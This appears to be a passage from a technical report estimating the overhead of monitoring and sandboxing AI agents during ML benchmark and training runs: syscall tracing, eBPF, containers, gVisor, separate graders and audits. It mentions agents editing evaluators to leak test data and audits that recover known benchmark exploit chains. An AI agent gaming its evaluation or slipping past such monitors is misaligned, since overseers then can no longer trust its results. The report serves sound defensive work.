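Tracing system calls catches the subprocess reads that an in-process check can miss. Its overhead depends mainly on the tracing method and how often the program opens or reads files.

The slower method is ptrace, the Linux mechanism that debuggers use, which interrupts the program at each system call. Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2026) used it in *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* to look for malicious behaviour in saved models. On a laptop without GPU computation, tracing added between 0.001 and 3.2 seconds when loading PyTorch and Keras models or running models in PyTorch, Keras and TensorFlow. Set-up before tracing took between 0.1 and 2.3 seconds.

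Tracing overhead depended little on model size during inference, because matrix operations don't make system calls, but it grew roughly in line with file size when a model was being loaded. Training combines long stretches of arithmetic with steady data reads, but Digregorio and colleagues did not time it, and their CPU-only tests leave out calls to the graphics driver. They recommend a faster mechanism than ptrace for continuous monitoring. For a grader that has to load a model from an untrusted agent, though, a few seconds of tracing is a small delay.

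The faster alternative is eBPF, which runs small, pre-checked programs inside the Linux kernel. *Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) uses it to track an agent's processes and the files they read and write. This increased end-to-end time by 0.2–3.5% in tests on bursts of agent activity rather than model training. The system marks any file that a tracked process writes, then any process that reads that file. If the marks started at the test files, the same method could detect test data that an edited evaluator leaves in a file for the next training run, but it records events without blocking them.

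Blocking adds a little more overhead. *ActPlane* (2026) describes a system that enforces rules on agents at the operating-system level. With 32 rules loaded, it added 1.9% to the time taken to replay a record of an agent's work and 6.5% to the time taken to build the Linux kernel. With 100 rules, the overhead stayed below 8.4%. Unlike the timings of the four regimes, the replay controls for variation in the language model's behaviour. No rule was triggered in these tests, so they don't measure the overhead of handling a refused request.

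Most of the added time came from starting processes. File operations took only a few microseconds longer. If a training set holds a million separate image files, and each file needs three operations that each take 5 microseconds longer, one pass through the data takes 15 seconds longer, or less if several processes share the reading. Packing the images into a few large files would reduce the added time further.

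Companies already run eBPF monitoring on large training jobs. *SysOM-AI* (2026) describes a tool for diagnosing slow training that uses about 200 MB of memory per machine and has been validated on more than 500 production jobs a day. The tool measures performance rather than access to test data, so it shows only that eBPF monitoring is practical at scale.

### Containers and virtual machines

A separate container or virtual machine gives stronger protection than a file rule, but it can slow the whole run. The most relevant measurement comes from *MaLV-OS* (2025), which used the MLPerf training benchmarks on one to eight GPUs. Training took 13% longer on average in a virtual machine with direct access to the GPUs than on the physical server. The slowdown was larger for image segmentation, which prepares much of its data on the CPU. It also tended to be larger on faster GPUs, because the same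 CPU delay is a bigger share of a shorter run. *MaLV-OS* proposes a new operating-system design to reduce this slowdown, so its choice of workloads may favor those with large slowdowns.

Outside machine learning, *HPC Containers for EBRAINS* (2026) reports that a GPU container ran a neuroscience simulation 12–19% slower than a native installation. The cause is unknown. The slowdown grew with the amount of computation, so a longer job wouldn't make it proportionally smaller.

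gVisor is a sandbox that handles a container's system calls in a separate program instead of passing them straight to the host's kernel. According to gVisor's *Performance Guide*, it adds no cost to ordinary memory access once the memory is set up, but its ptrace version is by far the slowest. In a deployment of healthcare agents, *Caging the Agents* (2026) found that sequential file reads took about 20–40% longer and that each network connection took 2–5 milliseconds more. The slower reads hardly affected those agents, which spent most of their time waiting for a language model.

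A training run may be more sensitive to slow reads. Reads that take 20–40% longer add 1–2% to the total time of a run that spends 5% of its time waiting for files, and 10–20% if it spends half its time waiting. Copying the training data into memory at the start would avoid most of the slowdown when the data fits.

Tan, Liu and Chen (2026) report in *Scaling Agentic-RL Sandboxes to the Millions with gVisor at Tencent* that Tencent runs millions of gVisor sandboxes a day to train agents by reinforcement learning. The company evidently finds the overhead acceptable for sandboxes in which agents act, but this is weak evidence that it would be acceptable for training a model on a GPU inside one.

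Start-up time is a smaller concern. *Goldilocks Isolation* (2025), which presents a competing product, measured 0.57 seconds for an ordinary Docker container, 0.68 for gVisor and 2.4 for the lightweight virtual machine Firecracker. GPUs add to start-up time; *MQFQ-Sticky* (2025) measured over 1.5 seconds to attach a GPU to a container and about 1.5 seconds more to load its libraries.

Applied to the ten-minute and ten-hour runs, these figures show which costs matter at each length:

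| Source of delay | Ten-minute run | Ten-hour run |
|---|---|---|
| One two-minute check | 2 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Starting a GPU container (3 seconds) | 3 seconds | 3 seconds |
| Operating-system file rules (1.9%) | 11 seconds | 11 minutes |
| Virtual machine (13%) | 1.3 minutes | 78 minutes |

The percentages come from other workloads, so the last two rows are only rough guides. Still, on a long run, a small continuous slowdown can easily add more time than the final check. A team that trains in a cloud virtual machine already has the 13% overhead, and adding a separate grader does not impose it on the training run a second time.

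### Hardware and data for a separate grader

In AIRA2, the grader runs in a container identical to the worker's, with a dedicated GPU. It runs in the foreground without a queue. Hambardzumyan and colleagues count eight GPUs for eight workers, so the grading container may use the worker's GPU while the worker waits. Each worker would then lose time during grading. A second GPU for each worker would double the hardware bill, and the grading GPUs would be idle most of the time. Several workers can share one grading GPU if the team accepts occasional queues.

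AIRA2's results suggest that some hardware is worth reserving for grading. Its mean percentile rank after 24 hours was 71.2 with four GPUs and 71.8 with eight, a difference well within the margin of error. A team with eight GPUs could therefore have used half of them for grading with little measurable loss at that point. After three hours the gap was three points, so the choice matters more for short searches. Eight GPUs without the hidden evaluation did no better after 24 hours than a single GPU with it.

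Apart from any performance lost because agents can't see the evaluator, AIRA2 can't train on the 20% of labelled data it reserves for evaluation. Hambardzumyan and colleagues acknowledge this as a short-term sacrifice but did not measure its effect separately. The baseline study gives some idea of the effect because it tested agents with less training data. It scored each agent's model by how much of the gap it closed between a trivial predictor and a published deep-learning model. Across eight tasks, the median score was 0.86 with all the training rows, 0.80 with half of them and 0.62 with a tenth. Since halving the data lowered the median by 0.06, losing a fifth would probably lower it by less. Eight tasks are too few for a firm estimate, and the loss could be much larger where labelled examples are scarce.

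Once the search is over, a team can retrain the chosen model with the held-out data included. This takes one more training run, which adds little compute to a search through hundreds of candidates. But the grader has not scored the retrained model, so the team needs a separate test set to check it.

### Audits and staff time

The cost of reviewing a run depends mostly on whether the review uses a language model. BenchShield's structural check, which applies fixed rules to the recorded events, needs no model and takes under two minutes per run. Zheng and colleagues put the cost of the full audit, which uses a team of language models, at $5–10 per run. For 1,000 runs, the structural check would take at most about 33 hours of machine time, while full audits would cost $5,000–10,000. Running the structural check on every run and auditing only those that might be selected or published would cost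 far less than auditing every run.

The system stores each run's evidence, so a team that changes its structural rules can judge old runs again without rerunning the agent.

Checking a task before any agent runs is cheaper still, because the team pays once per version of the task. BenchShield's advance audit cost about $2 per task and took an average of 2.5 to 7 minutes, depending on the benchmark. On Terminal-Bench 3, a single audit fully recovered an average of 66% of the known exploit chains, while five audits together recovered 77% for about $10 per task. If a workspace template serves 500 episodes, five audits cost about two cents per episode.

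Enforcement also takes staff time, which is harder to budget. Digregorio and colleagues estimate that an experienced analyst needs one or two working days to define normal behaviour for a new machine-learning framework, and between ten minutes and three hours to investigate each unfamiliar action. BenchShield works only with tasks formatted for the evaluation platform BenchFlow, so teams using other formats would have to convert their tasks.

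A closed environment also needs maintenance. Agents in the baseline study could not install packages, and one of 180 attempts failed because the task's evaluation function needed a library that was missing from the container. Running every evaluator in the finished container before the agents started would have caught this.
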